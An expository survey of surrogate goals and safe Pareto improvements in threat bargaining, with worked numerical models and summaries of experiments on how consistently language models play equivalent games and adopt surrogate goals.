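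An error in the response to real threats can be worse than any of the three cases. Suppose adding the surrogate goal accidentally raises the rate of concession to real threats from 49 to 51 percent, while the rate for surrogate threats stays below 51 percent. Real threats then become worth making, and the target's loss rises from 0 to 19.8.

The threatener might also combine the real and surrogate threats. Baumann notes that caring more about the surrogate goal doesn't rule this out, since a threatener may want to make the threat as large as possible. If the threatener loses 20 by carrying out a double threat, making one is worthwhile once the agent concedes more than two thirds of the time. If the agent concedes 70 percent of the time, the target loses 16 on average, including 9 from real harm. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that a threatener who wants to raise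 the stakes can make the surrogate threat bigger and has less reason to add the real one.

How much case (c) should worry a principal depends on how much harm the real threat would do. Suppose the principal thinks the situation is either case (a), where the surrogate goal leaves them 11.5 better off, or case (c), where it leaves them 5.2 worse off. The surrogate goal is worth having if the probability of case (a) is above 31 percent. If the real threat did 3,000 worth of harm instead of 30, that threshold would fall below half a percent, because the loss in case (c) comes entirely from concessions and doesn't grow with the harm. This is a strong argument for adopting the surrogate goal if the principal mainly fears catastrophe and has probabilities for the two cases.

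### The threatener has no margin

An SPI has to protect the threatener too. The threatener gets 10 from a concession and −10 from a refusal whichever threat it makes, so replacing real threats with surrogate ones gives it a margin of zero at every outcome. If surrogate threats win concessions less often than real ones would, each percentage point of difference lowers the threatener's average payoff by 0.2.

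In case (b) the threatener avoids this loss by ignoring the surrogate goal, unless it has already promised to make only surrogate threats or wrongly believes that the agent will concede 60 percent of the time. In either situation it earns 1 instead of 2, so the change is no longer a Pareto improvement, even though the target is much better off.

Payments between the players can't give both of them a margin at an outcome that already has the greatest total payoff, as in the token games of Sauerberg and Oesterheld. Here that total is 0, and the players reach it both when there is no threat and when the agent concedes. The target could still pay the threatener 1 whenever the threatener chose a surrogate threat. This would make up for a shortfall of five points, but it would also make surrogate threats worthwhile against any agent that concedes more than 45 percent of the time.

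### Noise, bias and the choice of words

Errors that vary randomly from one situation to the next are nearly harmless if the threatener can't see them. Suppose the agent concedes to real threats 60 percent of the time, and to surrogate threats 55 percent of the time in half of all situations and 65 percent in the other half. A threatener who can't tell these situations apart cares only about the average, which is 60 percent. Raising that average by one percentage point is enough to make the threatener switch to surrogate threats in every situation, which reduces the target's loss to 6.1.

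If the threatener can tell the situations apart, it makes surrogate threats where the agent is more likely to give in to them and real threats elsewhere. The target then loses (6.5 + 18)/2 = 12.25 on average, so about half the benefit is gone. A systematic bias of minus five points would remove all of it, because the threatener would never prefer the surrogate threat. But a constant bias is easier to correct than variation, because once somebody has measured it, they can remove it by adding five points everywhere.

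The threatener may also be able to create the situation that suits it by choosing how to word the threat, since an agent may respond differently to two descriptions of the same threat. Suppose the agent concedes to surrogate threats 45 percent of the time on average, the same rate as for real ones, but the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the variation is normally distributed and wordings are independent, a single wording has a 5 percent chance of producing a concession rate above one half. The chance that at least one wording does so is 39 percent with ten wordings and 99 percent with a hundred. A threatener with a copy of the agent could find such a wording before making any threat. The target would then be in case (c) even though the average error is zero.

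Without the surrogate goal, the threatener could still search for a persuasive wording of the real threat. If the agent's responses to real threats vary just as much with wording, trying ten wordings gives the threatener a 39 percent chance of finding one that makes the threat profitable. The surrogate goal adds ten wordings and raises the chance to 62 percent. So a surrogate goal gives the threatener extra attempts even when its errors look exactly like the ordinary variation in the agent's behaviour.

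Against such an opponent, the principal has to bound the largest error over all the wordings the opponent might try. A good average on a fixed set of test scenarios doesn't provide that bound. The search is less of a problem when the threatener already benefits from real threats, because finding an especially effective surrogate threat gives it more reason to switch. If ten wordings have concession rates spread around 60 percent, the best one gets concessions about 64.6 percent of the time on average, and the principal loses about 6.5 instead of 18.

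### Valuing the surrogate goal slightly more

When the two rates are equal, the threatener has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this about their own version, in which the agent cares equally about both. DiGiovanni instead describes a surrogate goal as one the agent values "slightly more" than the original. This deliberate difference can redirect threats, but it has to be larger than any error the threatener can see.

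Suppose the agent's concession rate for surrogate threats is three points too high or three points too low, with equal probability, and the threatener can tell which. The table gives the target's average loss with no tilt and with a tilt of four points:

| Concedes to real threats | Loss with no surrogate goal | Loss with no tilt | Loss with a tilt of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 12.15 | 6.4 |
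| 48% | 0 | 2.55 | 2.75 |
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tilt works as intended in the top row, where even an agent that errs on the low side concedes to surrogate threats 61 percent of the time. But it also exposes an agent that was safe at 45 percent. With errors of up to *n* points and a tilt of *t* points, case (c) can occur whenever the default rate is within *t* + *n* points below one half. To redirect every threat, *t* must exceed *n*, which at least doubles this range compared with no tilt.

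DiGiovanni expresses the tilt as a cost ratio, α. The agent is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. An α above 1 compensates the threatener for the risk that the agent won't respond as promised. In the model, α = 1.1 means that a surrogate threat costing 9.1 gets the same concessions as a real threat costing 10. If the agent concedes to real threats 60 percent of the time, the threatener will switch to surrogate threats as long as the agent concedes to them more than 58.1 percent of the time. Surrogate threats also become worthwhile against any agent with a default rate above 1/(1 + α), or 47.6 percent.

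DiGiovanni calls a surrogate goal with a very small tilt an "(approximate) SPI", and argues that neither side would have an incentive to change its demands, except perhaps for a tiny increase by the threatener. That seems right when the threatener would have made a threat anyway. But if making a threat was slightly worse for the threatener than not making one, a tiny tilt can cause a threat that would not otherwise have happened.

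Baumann had already argued against large departures in either direction. He calls a surrogate goal threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. A friendly goal helps extortionists gain resources, while a hostile one gives them a reason to punish its adoption by targeting what the target really values. But neutrality is hard to maintain, because how hard each threat is to carry out changes with circumstances. Baumann's example of a surrogate goal is preventing the creation of a platinum sphere of a particular size, and better mining technology could make such a sphere cheap to produce. He hoped the idea might be "sufficiently robust to small perturbations". In the threat model, its robustness depends on how close the default is to the point where threats become worth making.

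The tilt also has to be large enough to allow for what the target doesn't know about the threatener. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that without private information, an infinitesimal concession would be enough. But threateners may know things about their own costs that make the original goal the better one to attack. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models this with two independent random payoffs that only the threatener sees, one from carrying out the real threat and one from carrying out the surrogate threat. Both are normally distributed with variance 1. The real threat's payoff has mean 0 and the surrogate's has mean μ, which measures the tilt. The threatener chooses the surrogate threat whenever that threat has the higher payoff.

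The cost of the tilt comes from bargaining. Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that splits the gains from agreement according to what each side would get if talks failed. If the threatener has less to lose from carrying out a threat, it can demand more. On average this costs the target half the expected amount by which the surrogate payoff exceeds the real one (counting zero when it doesn't), multiplied by a number *k* between 0 and 1 for how credible the threat is. Baumann's formulas give these values:

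| Tilt (μ) | Chance that the threat targets the surrogate goal | Target's bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28*k* |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60*k* |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03*k* |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50*k* |

The first unit of tilt redirects another 26 percent of threats and adds 0.32*k* to the bargaining loss, while the third redirects only another 6 percent and adds 0.48*k*. There is some loss even with no tilt, because the threatener uses the surrogate threat exactly when doing so strengthens its position. Baumann concludes that the target can't have both a negligible bargaining loss and a high chance of redirecting threats. He adds that for some values of the harm and the credibility, a surrogate goal may not be worthwhile at any tilt. That can't happen in his normal example, because a sufficiently unattractive surrogate goal redirects very few threats but still prevents more harm than it adds in bargaining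 losses. The model also assumes that a threat will be made, so it leaves out the losses in case (c).

If the threatener doubts that the surrogate goal is genuine, the gap between the concession rates for surrogate and real threats has to be even larger. Baumann points out that people judge an agent's values largely by what it spends effort on, and an ideal surrogate goal takes no effort away from the original one. Suppose the threatener expects no concessions to surrogate threats if the goal is a pretence. If the target concedes to real threats 60 percent of the time and to surrogate threats 65 percent of the time, the threatener will switch to surrogate threats only if it is more than 92 percent sure that the goal is genuine. Raising the surrogate rate to 80 percent lowers the required confidence to 75 percent, but it also raises the target's loss from 6.5 to 8.

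The agent could instead keep its default response to surrogate threats and concede less often to real ones, an option that Oesterheld and colleagues mention but don't test. If it concedes to 57 percent of real threats and 60 percent of surrogate ones, the threatener switches to surrogate threats and still earns 2, while the target loses 6. This doesn't create new threats, because the agent never concedes more often than it did by default. If the agent concedes to surrogate threats less often than intended, the threatener bears the loss, since real threats now earn it less too. Oesterheld and colleagues think the main drawback is that some threateners may ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence. The agent would refuse these threateners more often, so they would carry out more real threats. At 57 percent, the target's loss from such a threatener is 18.6 instead of 18, but if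 the agent conceded to only 30 percent of real threats, it would be 24.

### Kovařík's objections and the replies

A principal may create a mismatch deliberately. In the threat model, the target loses 6 from a surrogate threat if the agent concedes 60 percent of the time, and nothing if it always refuses. Once threats have moved to the surrogate goal, the principal would therefore prefer an agent that always refuses. A threatener who foresees this will keep making real threats, as in case (b). This incentive is the core of a set of objections that the researcher Vojta Kovařík formalized.

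Kovařík argues that, besides the assumptions about dominated actions and isomorphic games, SPIs require everyone to behave outside the game as if SPIs didn't exist. To illustrate the ideal conditions, Kovařík imagines a "Surrogate Fairy" who appears after the representatives have left with binding instructions and offers the principals a contract nobody expected. In reality, people may know for years that such contracts are available, and may choose more aggressive representatives as a result. DiGiovanni links this objection to foreknowledge independence, the condition that an agent makes the same demands it would have made had it known the other side wouldn't take part.

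Kovařík's main example is a caravan that meets bandits. If the bandits are armed and the caravan gives in, each side ends up with 3. If it resists, each ends up with −2. Under the SPI the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as though they had weapons, which improves the caravan's payoff whatever it does:

| Caravan's payoff | Gives in | Resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Armed bandits** | 3 | −2 |
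| **Unarmed bandits** | 4 | 9 |

But the merchant who sends out the caravan can now do better by telling it to resist. If a share ε of the bandits still carry weapons, a caravan that always resists earns 9(1 − ε) − 2ε, and one that always gives in earns 4(1 − ε) + 3ε. Resisting is therefore better once more than half the bandits have adopted the SPI. This can happen without any merchant planning it. If the more profitable kinds of caravan become more common over time, unarmed robbery spreads first and resistance follows.

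The bandits would then do better as farmers, which pays 1. That seems like a good outcome, so Kovařík replaces the bandits with rangers, who also keep the forest clear of monsters. If the rangers leave, a caravan that sets out loses 1, so the merchants stay at home. The merchants end up with 0 and the rangers with 1, where each had 3 before the SPI.

The result depends on the wider setting. The bandits will refuse the SPI if they can visibly commit to keeping their weapons before the merchants decide, and the caravans will give in as before. If the same parties keep meeting indefinitely, the bandits can come unarmed and threaten to bring the weapons back if the caravans start resisting. Kovařík concludes that SPIs will work in some settings and fail in others, perhaps in more than one would expect.

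Oesterheld accepts that the problem is real but considers the assumption less unrealistic than Kovařík does. He agrees it would be a problem if he planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in twenty years and made many decisions differently in the meantime because of that plan. An agent that changes its own goals immediately doesn't have this problem, since the new goals guide everything it does afterwards. The problem also doesn't arise in an isolated dispute where two parties each send a lawyer and sign a contract to pay the lawyers according to the transformed game. A client may beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer earns more by ignoring this. The client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer from the start, though many people would use their usual one.

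Another reply is that treating both kinds of robbery alike is too weak a commitment, because a caravan that always resists satisfies it. The caravan should instead commit to working out how it would respond if all bandits were armed, and to responding to unarmed bandits the same way. The bandits should put down their weapons only for a caravan that has made this stronger commitment. Kovařík agrees that it would answer the objection, but doubts that people or institutions could make it, because a world without SPIs might differ from theirs in so many ways. Kovařík finds it more plausible that very advanced AI systems could.

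A caravan could also make the commitment on its own and build a reputation for keeping it, so that bandits would use toy guns against it and real guns against its competitors. If they kept using real guns, the caravan would be no worse off. Kovařík answers that bandits can see whether a caravan accepts the SPI, but not whether it resists more often than it would have without SPIs. Toy guns are also cheaper, so bandits might attack more often, as in case (c). The caravan could require them to make a toy-gun attack almost as costly as a real one. But it would still have to leave toy guns slightly more attractive, so the arrangement would no longer strictly be a Pareto improvement.

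Kovařík also raises smaller objections. A party that expects further negotiations might refuse an SPI that would help it now, hoping to look tough and get a better offer. An agent that fears water guns as much as real ones might waste effort campaigning to ban them. Baumann suggests avoiding such waste by keeping the surrogate goal dormant until somebody makes a threat, though this requires the agent to recognise threats reliably.

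More recent work treats the objection as a question about the order of decisions. DiGiovanni notes that if an agent adopts the surrogate goal before it settles its demands, whoever sets those demands cares about the surrogate threats and doesn't want to provoke them. If the demands are settled first, the threats can't hurt whoever sets them. DiGiovanni leaves open whether others could trust such an agent after checking only its goals, or would also have to verify how it would have bargained without SPIs.

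## How closely do people and language models match their own play across equivalent situations?

Under the isomorphism assumption, only actions and payoffs matter. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people choosing between equilibria also consider much else. If two people will win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, the payoffs give them no reason to prefer heads, but most people say heads because they expect the other person to say it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. Focal points depend on labels, customs and shared history, which a payoff table leaves out.

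In a standoff, a focal point can decide who wins. Suppose Aliceland's army is famous. In the Demand Game, both representatives then expect Aliceland to demand the desert and Bobbesia to refrain, and they act accordingly. If the countries ban armies, the representatives need another clue, such as which leader lives closer to the desert. If Bobbesia's leader lives closer, Aliceland may get 0 instead of 2, even though the representatives see the same payoffs in both standoffs.

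Oesterheld and Conitzer anticipate the objection and reply that context that affects play should count as additional information, separate from the actions and payoffs. The isomorphism assumption would then not apply to such games unless the context is translated along with the actions. They don't formalize context.

Under this reply, matching payoff tables are no longer enough to establish an SPI, because the principals also need to know which features of a situation influence their representatives. They can't learn this from game theory. Translating the context may also be hard when the new game is meant to remove part of that context, as with the armies. And if the principals treat every difference as relevant, no two games are equivalent and the assumption never applies.

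Oesterheld and Conitzer note that Harsanyi and Selten discussed a similar requirement for theories of equilibrium selection. But a requirement can be sensible for a theory without describing how people or programs behave. The random games that Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated don't test the assumption either, because nobody plays them.

### The same game under another name

In a classic experiment, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had students play a Prisoner's Dilemma over several rounds, calling it the Community Game for some and the Wall Street Game for others. In the first round, about two thirds of the students cooperated in the Community Game and about one third in the Wall Street Game. The game's name predicted their choices much better than the students' reputations did.

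A new name changed each player's rate of cooperation by about 33 percentage points. For comparison, token games for Chicken with Concede can tolerate a mismatch of at most about 7.7 percent if the players have no beliefs about default play.

Language models can be even more sensitive. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, define two descriptions of a game as payoff-equivalent if they offer the same actions and payoffs up to relabelling. They apply this definition to an earlier experiment by Lorè and Heydari, reading the cooperation rates off its published charts. Three models had played each game 300 times as a business meeting between chief executives, and 300 times as a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. In Chicken, cooperating means swerving:

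| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, business | Prisoner's Dilemma, friends | Chicken, business | Chicken, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3% | 91% | 14% | 93% |

A shift this large could make an SPI leave both players much worse off. Suppose two copies of GPT-4 would have played Chicken with Concede as friends, but a contract setting up the 0.5*v* + 2.5 token game makes the interaction look like business. At the rates in the table, they would go from swerving nearly every time and getting 3 each to clashing every time and getting −2 each.

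One defense of the isomorphism assumption is that friendship changes the payoffs. People care how well their friends do, so the two stories may describe different games once the payoffs include that concern. This defense may well be right, but it doesn't help principals who have to judge equivalence from the numbers in a contract.

A model can also be consistent without being competent. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 looks the most consistent of the three models because it seldom cooperates under either description, and that a model could be perfectly consistent by ignoring the game. Such a model would satisfy outcome correspondence, but few principals would want it to represent them.

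A token game changes the labels too, since it replaces meaningful actions with arbitrary symbols. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested nearly this change. Four models played a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves for 50 rounds, giving only the name of an action each time. The experimenters changed the description step by step, and recorded how often the first player cooperated:

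| Description | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, same payoffs | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, each payoff *x* changed to 2*x* + 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated almost every time when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect. Rescaling the payoffs made little difference, but neutral labels cut their cooperation by 42 to 64 points. The smallest model went from almost never cooperating to always cooperating without any change of labels.

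Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also measured which action Llama-3-8B's intermediate results favoured after each layer. With the usual labels, the probability of Cooperate rises to about 95 percent near the end, and the final layer cuts it to 39 percent. When the labels are Circle and Square instead, the late rise disappears. They conclude that the words themselves trigger the rise.

These percentages probably exaggerate what would happen in a single game, because a model playing 50 rounds against a copy of itself can turn a small initial difference into a large one. Repeated runs with neutral labels also varied widely. The results depend on reasoning too, since when Llama-3-70B reasoned step by step, it defected almost every time even with the usual labels.

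Another of their games, Battle of the Sexes, is closer to the disputes that SPIs are meant for. It has two equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. When two different models played it without reasoning, eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on Opera, the first player's favourite, whichever model had that role. Opera was also the first action listed, so either the player's role or the order of the actions could explain the result. If the order matters, listing the symbols of a token game differently could change who wins.

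### The same game in other units

Most token games also rescale the payoffs. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested how this affects five models released in 2025 and 2026. The models played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves, with actions called Option A and Option B and payoffs stated as penalties. The experimenters multiplied every penalty by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 200 games per model at each factor. Game theory predicts no effect, but cooperation changed in all five models:

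| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

A range like this is positive even if the scale has no effect, because the ten rates differ by chance. To test whether chance explained the observed ranges, Han and colleagues randomly reassigned the scales among the games thousands of times. At most about 0.25 percent of the reassignments produced ranges as large as the observed ones.

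The scaling factors span five orders of magnitude, and the largest departures occurred at the small end, where the penalties were fractions. The token games for Chicken with Concede multiply payoffs by between 0.5 and about 1.1, so rescaling alone should change play less in them than in the table. Still, even the smallest range exceeds the 7.7 percent tolerance.

The models also reacted in different directions. When Han and colleagues pooled all five models, the range fell to 15.4 points, smaller than the range for three of the individual models. An average over models therefore poorly predicts how any one representative will behave.

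Instructions didn't make the models' play consistent across scales either. Each agent was told it was cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated *more* when told they were selfish. For Gemini, the selfish instruction raised cooperation by 46 points at those scales and lowered it by 22 points at the larger ones. A principal who gives a representative the same instruction in both games may therefore make it more cooperative in one and less cooperative in the other.

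These results may be consistent with the isomorphism assumption, because the models may not be playing for the stated penalties alone. The prompt's criminal interrogation story and its instruction about character don't scale with the penalties, and a model may give them some weight of their own. Han and colleagues therefore limit their prediction of no effect to agents that care only about the penalties and ignore how the numbers are written.

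### Explicit payoffs and time to reason

Writing the payoffs down can also change how models play. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety scenarios based on simple games, tested 14 models on the same stories with and without explicit payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, adding the payoffs raised the share of equilibrium choices by 7.7 points on average and lowered the share of choices that were best for the players as a group by 10.6 points. A token game usually has to supply a payoff table, which real disputes seldom have.

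The same benchmark included 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs and no story. On average, the models chose the equilibrium action 91.2 percent of the time. Most chose it nearly always, but across all models, about 9 percent of choices on average were still an action that the theory assumes representatives never take.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026) provides more reassuring evidence from an asymmetric version of Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The experimenters worded the game in 12 ways. When the models could reason first and the payoffs favoured one action, their play differed by a statistically significant amount between wordings in only 3 of 42 cases, about as many as would be expected by chance. In one of the two roles, Gemma 4 gave the same answer all 40 times for 65 of 72 versions of the prompt.

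This suggests that some of the inconsistency in other studies comes from models answering without thinking, or from games in which several considerations compete. But wording has little room to affect the choice when the payoffs clearly favour one action, and SPIs are most useful in standoffs where the payoffs don't. Also, 40 replies per wording would usually be too few to detect a difference of a few points.

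### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

In an April 2026 paper, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make models consistent rather than measure how consistent they are by default. They wanted a model to respond to a threat to burn money as it would have responded to an ordinary threat. They believe these are the first experiments on surrogate goals.

GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which were then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost it. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model acts for the target and decides whether to give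 in.

Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which makes the task trivial because an agent that refuses every threat already treats them all alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. To get a useful baseline, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote long instructions telling the models to maximize expected utility, ignore threats that wouldn't hurt the user, and give in to highly effective ones. The "default behaviour" in the experiment is therefore partly a product of these instructions.

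They compared three main methods:

- **Prompting.** The model reads an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one, with examples of how to tell surrogate threats from other threats.
- **Fine-tuning.** The experimenters train the model further on surrogate threats paired with answers to the corresponding ordinary threats. They also train it to keep its usual responses to ordinary threats and to refuse pointless ones.
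- **Three steps.** One prompt asks whether somebody is threatening to burn their own banknotes. If so, a second prompt has the model rewrite the threat as an ordinary one. A third prompt, in a new context that needn't mention surrogate goals, asks for a response to the rewritten threat.

In one variant of the three-step method, a fine-tuned model did the rewriting.

For each scenario *s*, let pₛ be the probability that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat, and qₛ the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The main score is the mean squared error, the average of

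(qₛ − pₛ)²

over all scenarios. To estimate the probabilities, the experimenters collected 20 answers per scenario. If a model refused to answer, they asked again up to 20 times, and they dropped the scenario if they still couldn't get 20 answers.

### Which method worked best?

Oesterheld and colleagues found that, across the models they used, fine-tuning came closest to the original behaviour, the three-step method was a close second, and prompting did much worse. The comparison between the top two methods is weak, however. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which often refused to translate threats in the three-step method. Only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers in that test, and they greyed out those results. They also needed most scenarios for training, which left 32 to test the fully fine-tuned models.

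The method's errors could be large in the 46 scenarios without answers. If it were perfect in the 55 scenarios with answers but off by 30 points in the rest, the mean squared error over all 101 would be 0.041 instead of zero. A refusal can itself be a mismatch, since a representative that won't answer may not be doing what it would have done by default. Refusals may well be more common for the most serious threats, where a mismatch would matter most.

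GPT-3.5 also learned to match its own behaviour better when trained on its own answers than on GPT-4's. The difference didn't come from how often GPT-4 conceded, because Oesterheld and colleagues had removed surplus answers from the GPT-4 data so that it contained the right share of concessions. The training was meant to keep GPT-3.5 behaving like itself, whereas training on a stronger model's answers often improves a weaker model.

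### Side effects

A surrogate goal should change only how an agent responds to surrogate threats. Fine-tuning and the three-step method kept responses to ordinary threats close to the original and generally did not make models more likely to give in to pointless threats. Prompting did poorly on ordinary threats and gave inconsistent results on pointless ones.

Oesterheld and colleagues also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Prompting changed them by a little over 5 points when models reasoned first and by more than 10 when they didn't. Fine-tuning, which did best on surrogate threats, changed them by about 9 points. The three-step method's smaller effect on these scenarios is the main reason Oesterheld and colleagues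 favour it.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus's scores much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, but didn't hurt GPT-4's.

They also checked whether surrogate goals changed the models' attitudes, using 100 statements on each of 22 themes. All the methods had small effects or none. However, the models refused so often that only 197 of the 2,200 statements could be compared across all of them. None of the 197 were about wanting to acquire wealth, a theme where one might expect a goal about money to have an effect.

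The models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones follow complicated instructions better, which should help them detect and translate threats. They may also infer more readily that burning money does the user no harm, which could make prompting less reliable. Han and colleagues show that newer models aren't automatically consistent across equivalent games, so principals would have to test the model they intend to use.

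### Why an estimated squared error can be negative

Suppose a model gives in to a threat half the time, and someone asks it the same question 20 times in each of two batches. The observed rates will usually differ by chance, even though the true rate is the same. Their squared difference averages 0.025, and taking the square root would give an apparent error of about 16 percentage points between the model and itself.

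Oesterheld and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the part of the squared difference that chance explains. If x̄ and ȳ are the two observed rates, s²ₓ and s²ᵧ are the usual unbiased estimates of the variance of a single answer, and each batch has *n* answers, their estimate is

(x̄ − ȳ)² − s²ₓ/*n* − s²ᵧ/*n*.

This equals the true squared difference on average, but it can be negative. If the model gives in 10 times out of 20 in both batches, the first term is zero and the other two subtract about 0.013 each, so the estimate is −0.026. A negative estimate means the observed rates were closer than chance usually makes them. Fine-tuning and the three-step method both got negative estimates for ordinary threats, which is compatible with a perfect match or a small error.

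The size of the errors that the score can miss depends on the amount of noise. If a perfect agent gives in half the time in all 101 scenarios, its average score has a standard error of about 0.0036, so it would usually score between −0.007 and 0.007. An agent off by 8 percentage points everywhere would have a true mean squared error of about 0.0064, which is inside that range. If the agent gives in only 10 percent of the time, the noise is lower, but errors of about 5 points are still hard to rule out. Errors of 3 points can be enough to prompt threats that nobody would otherwise have made. To detect an error of that size in the overall score, the experimenters would need about 140 answers per scenario on each side instead of 20.

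### What the average leaves out

Even an exact mean squared error says little about the worst case. With 100 scenarios, all of these patterns give 0.001:

| Scenarios with an error | Size of each error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 0.001 |
| 10 | 10 points | 0.001 |
| 1 | 32 points | 0.001 |

Oesterheld and colleagues read 0.001 as an error of about 3 points, which is right only for the first pattern. In the last pattern, the average error is 0.3 points, but one scenario has an error of 32 points, and a threatener who found that scenario could exploit it.

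The experiment couldn't reliably identify such a scenario. With 20 answers on each side, the standard error of the difference in a single scenario can be as high as 16 points. A gap of 32 points is two standard errors, so even a perfect agent would show gaps about that large in four or five of the 101 scenarios by chance. Detecting a 3-point error in one particular scenario could take more than 2,000 answers per side.

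The squared error also doesn't show the direction of the error, but the average *signed* difference would, and it can be calculated from the same answers. Its standard error from sampling would be at most about 1.6 points, so the data are much better suited to finding an overall bias than isolated failures.

Some failures are easier to count. For the three-step method, somebody could read each translation and judge whether it was correct. Suppose all 101 were. If the scenarios are independent, a true failure rate of 3 percent would still produce a perfect record about one time in twenty. A perfect record therefore supports an upper limit of about 3 percent at the usual 95 percent level, and smaller tests support less:

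| Scenarios tested without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 55 | 5.3% |
| 101 | 2.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If these were the only failures, 101 successes would be enough for the *v* + 1 token game in Chicken with Concede, which tolerates 7.1 percent. The Demand Game with a 2 percent chance of war and a risk of secret armies tolerates only 1.2 percent, so it would require about 250 successes.

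These limits apply only to scenarios like the ones tested. Oesterheld and colleagues treat their 101 scenarios as independent draws from a larger population, but one model wrote all of them, and every surrogate threat involves burning money. Real threateners may choose situations that no test covered. The scores also compare rates of giving in, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the agent would have made the same choice on a particular occasion.

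Nobody plays the threatener in the experiment, so it doesn't test whether threateners would believe in the surrogate goal, switch to threatening it, or search for a wording that makes the agent give in. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could compare how much other agents extract with surrogate threats and with ordinary ones.

They suggest this for situations where it isn't clear what a matching response would be. In their scenarios, the target can only give in or refuse. But a business threatened with negative advertising might run positive advertisements in reply, and that response has no obvious equivalent when the threat is to burn money. A squared error can't be calculated until somebody decides which responses to treat as equivalent.

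## Which designs depend least on a close match?

Small changes in wording, labels or stakes can alter how a representative plays, and ruling out an error of even a few points takes a lot of testing. One way to avoid this problem is to never give the representative a second game. The representative decides how to play the original game, and a rule fixed in advance converts the result into something better. Other designs keep the second game but limit the harm a mismatch can do, or let outsiders detect some kinds of mismatch.

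### Decide first, convert afterwards

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider players who can credibly reveal what they would have done in the original game. The players first commit to a rule that replaces each default outcome with one at least as good for everyone. The match is then exact by construction, so nobody has to assume that players treat isomorphic games alike. Such a rule is an SPI if it improves at least one outcome that could occur by default. Such an SPI therefore exists whenever some outcome that remains after deleting dominated actions isn't Pareto-optimal.

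Conversion rules cover some games that token games can't. In Symmetric Chicken, where nobody can concede, payments between the players can't produce an SPI. But a conversion rule can replace a crash, which gives each player −9, with mutual swerving, which gives each player 3, and leave the other three outcomes unchanged.

Revealing the default is the hard part. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the ability to do this "a strong assumption", though it might hold for a player who plans to copy a public figure or follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. Asking the players isn't enough. Suppose two drivers know that the rule turns a crash into 3 each. If the other driver reports "Dare", a driver gets 3 for reporting "Dare" and 1 for reporting "Swerve". If the other reports "Swerve", the payoffs are 5 and 3. Both will therefore report "Dare", and a driver who would have won 5 under the default gets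 only 3.

### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid relying on the players' word by having computer programs play the game and read each other's code. A renegotiation program has two parts. The default program is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted, and the renegotiation function maps each outcome to one at least as good for both players. When it meets another program, it follows these steps:

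1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default program against the other program and stops.
2. It works out the outcome that the two default programs would produce against each other.
3. It applies both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If the functions give the same result, it plays its part of that result.
5. If they give different results, it plays its part of the default outcome.

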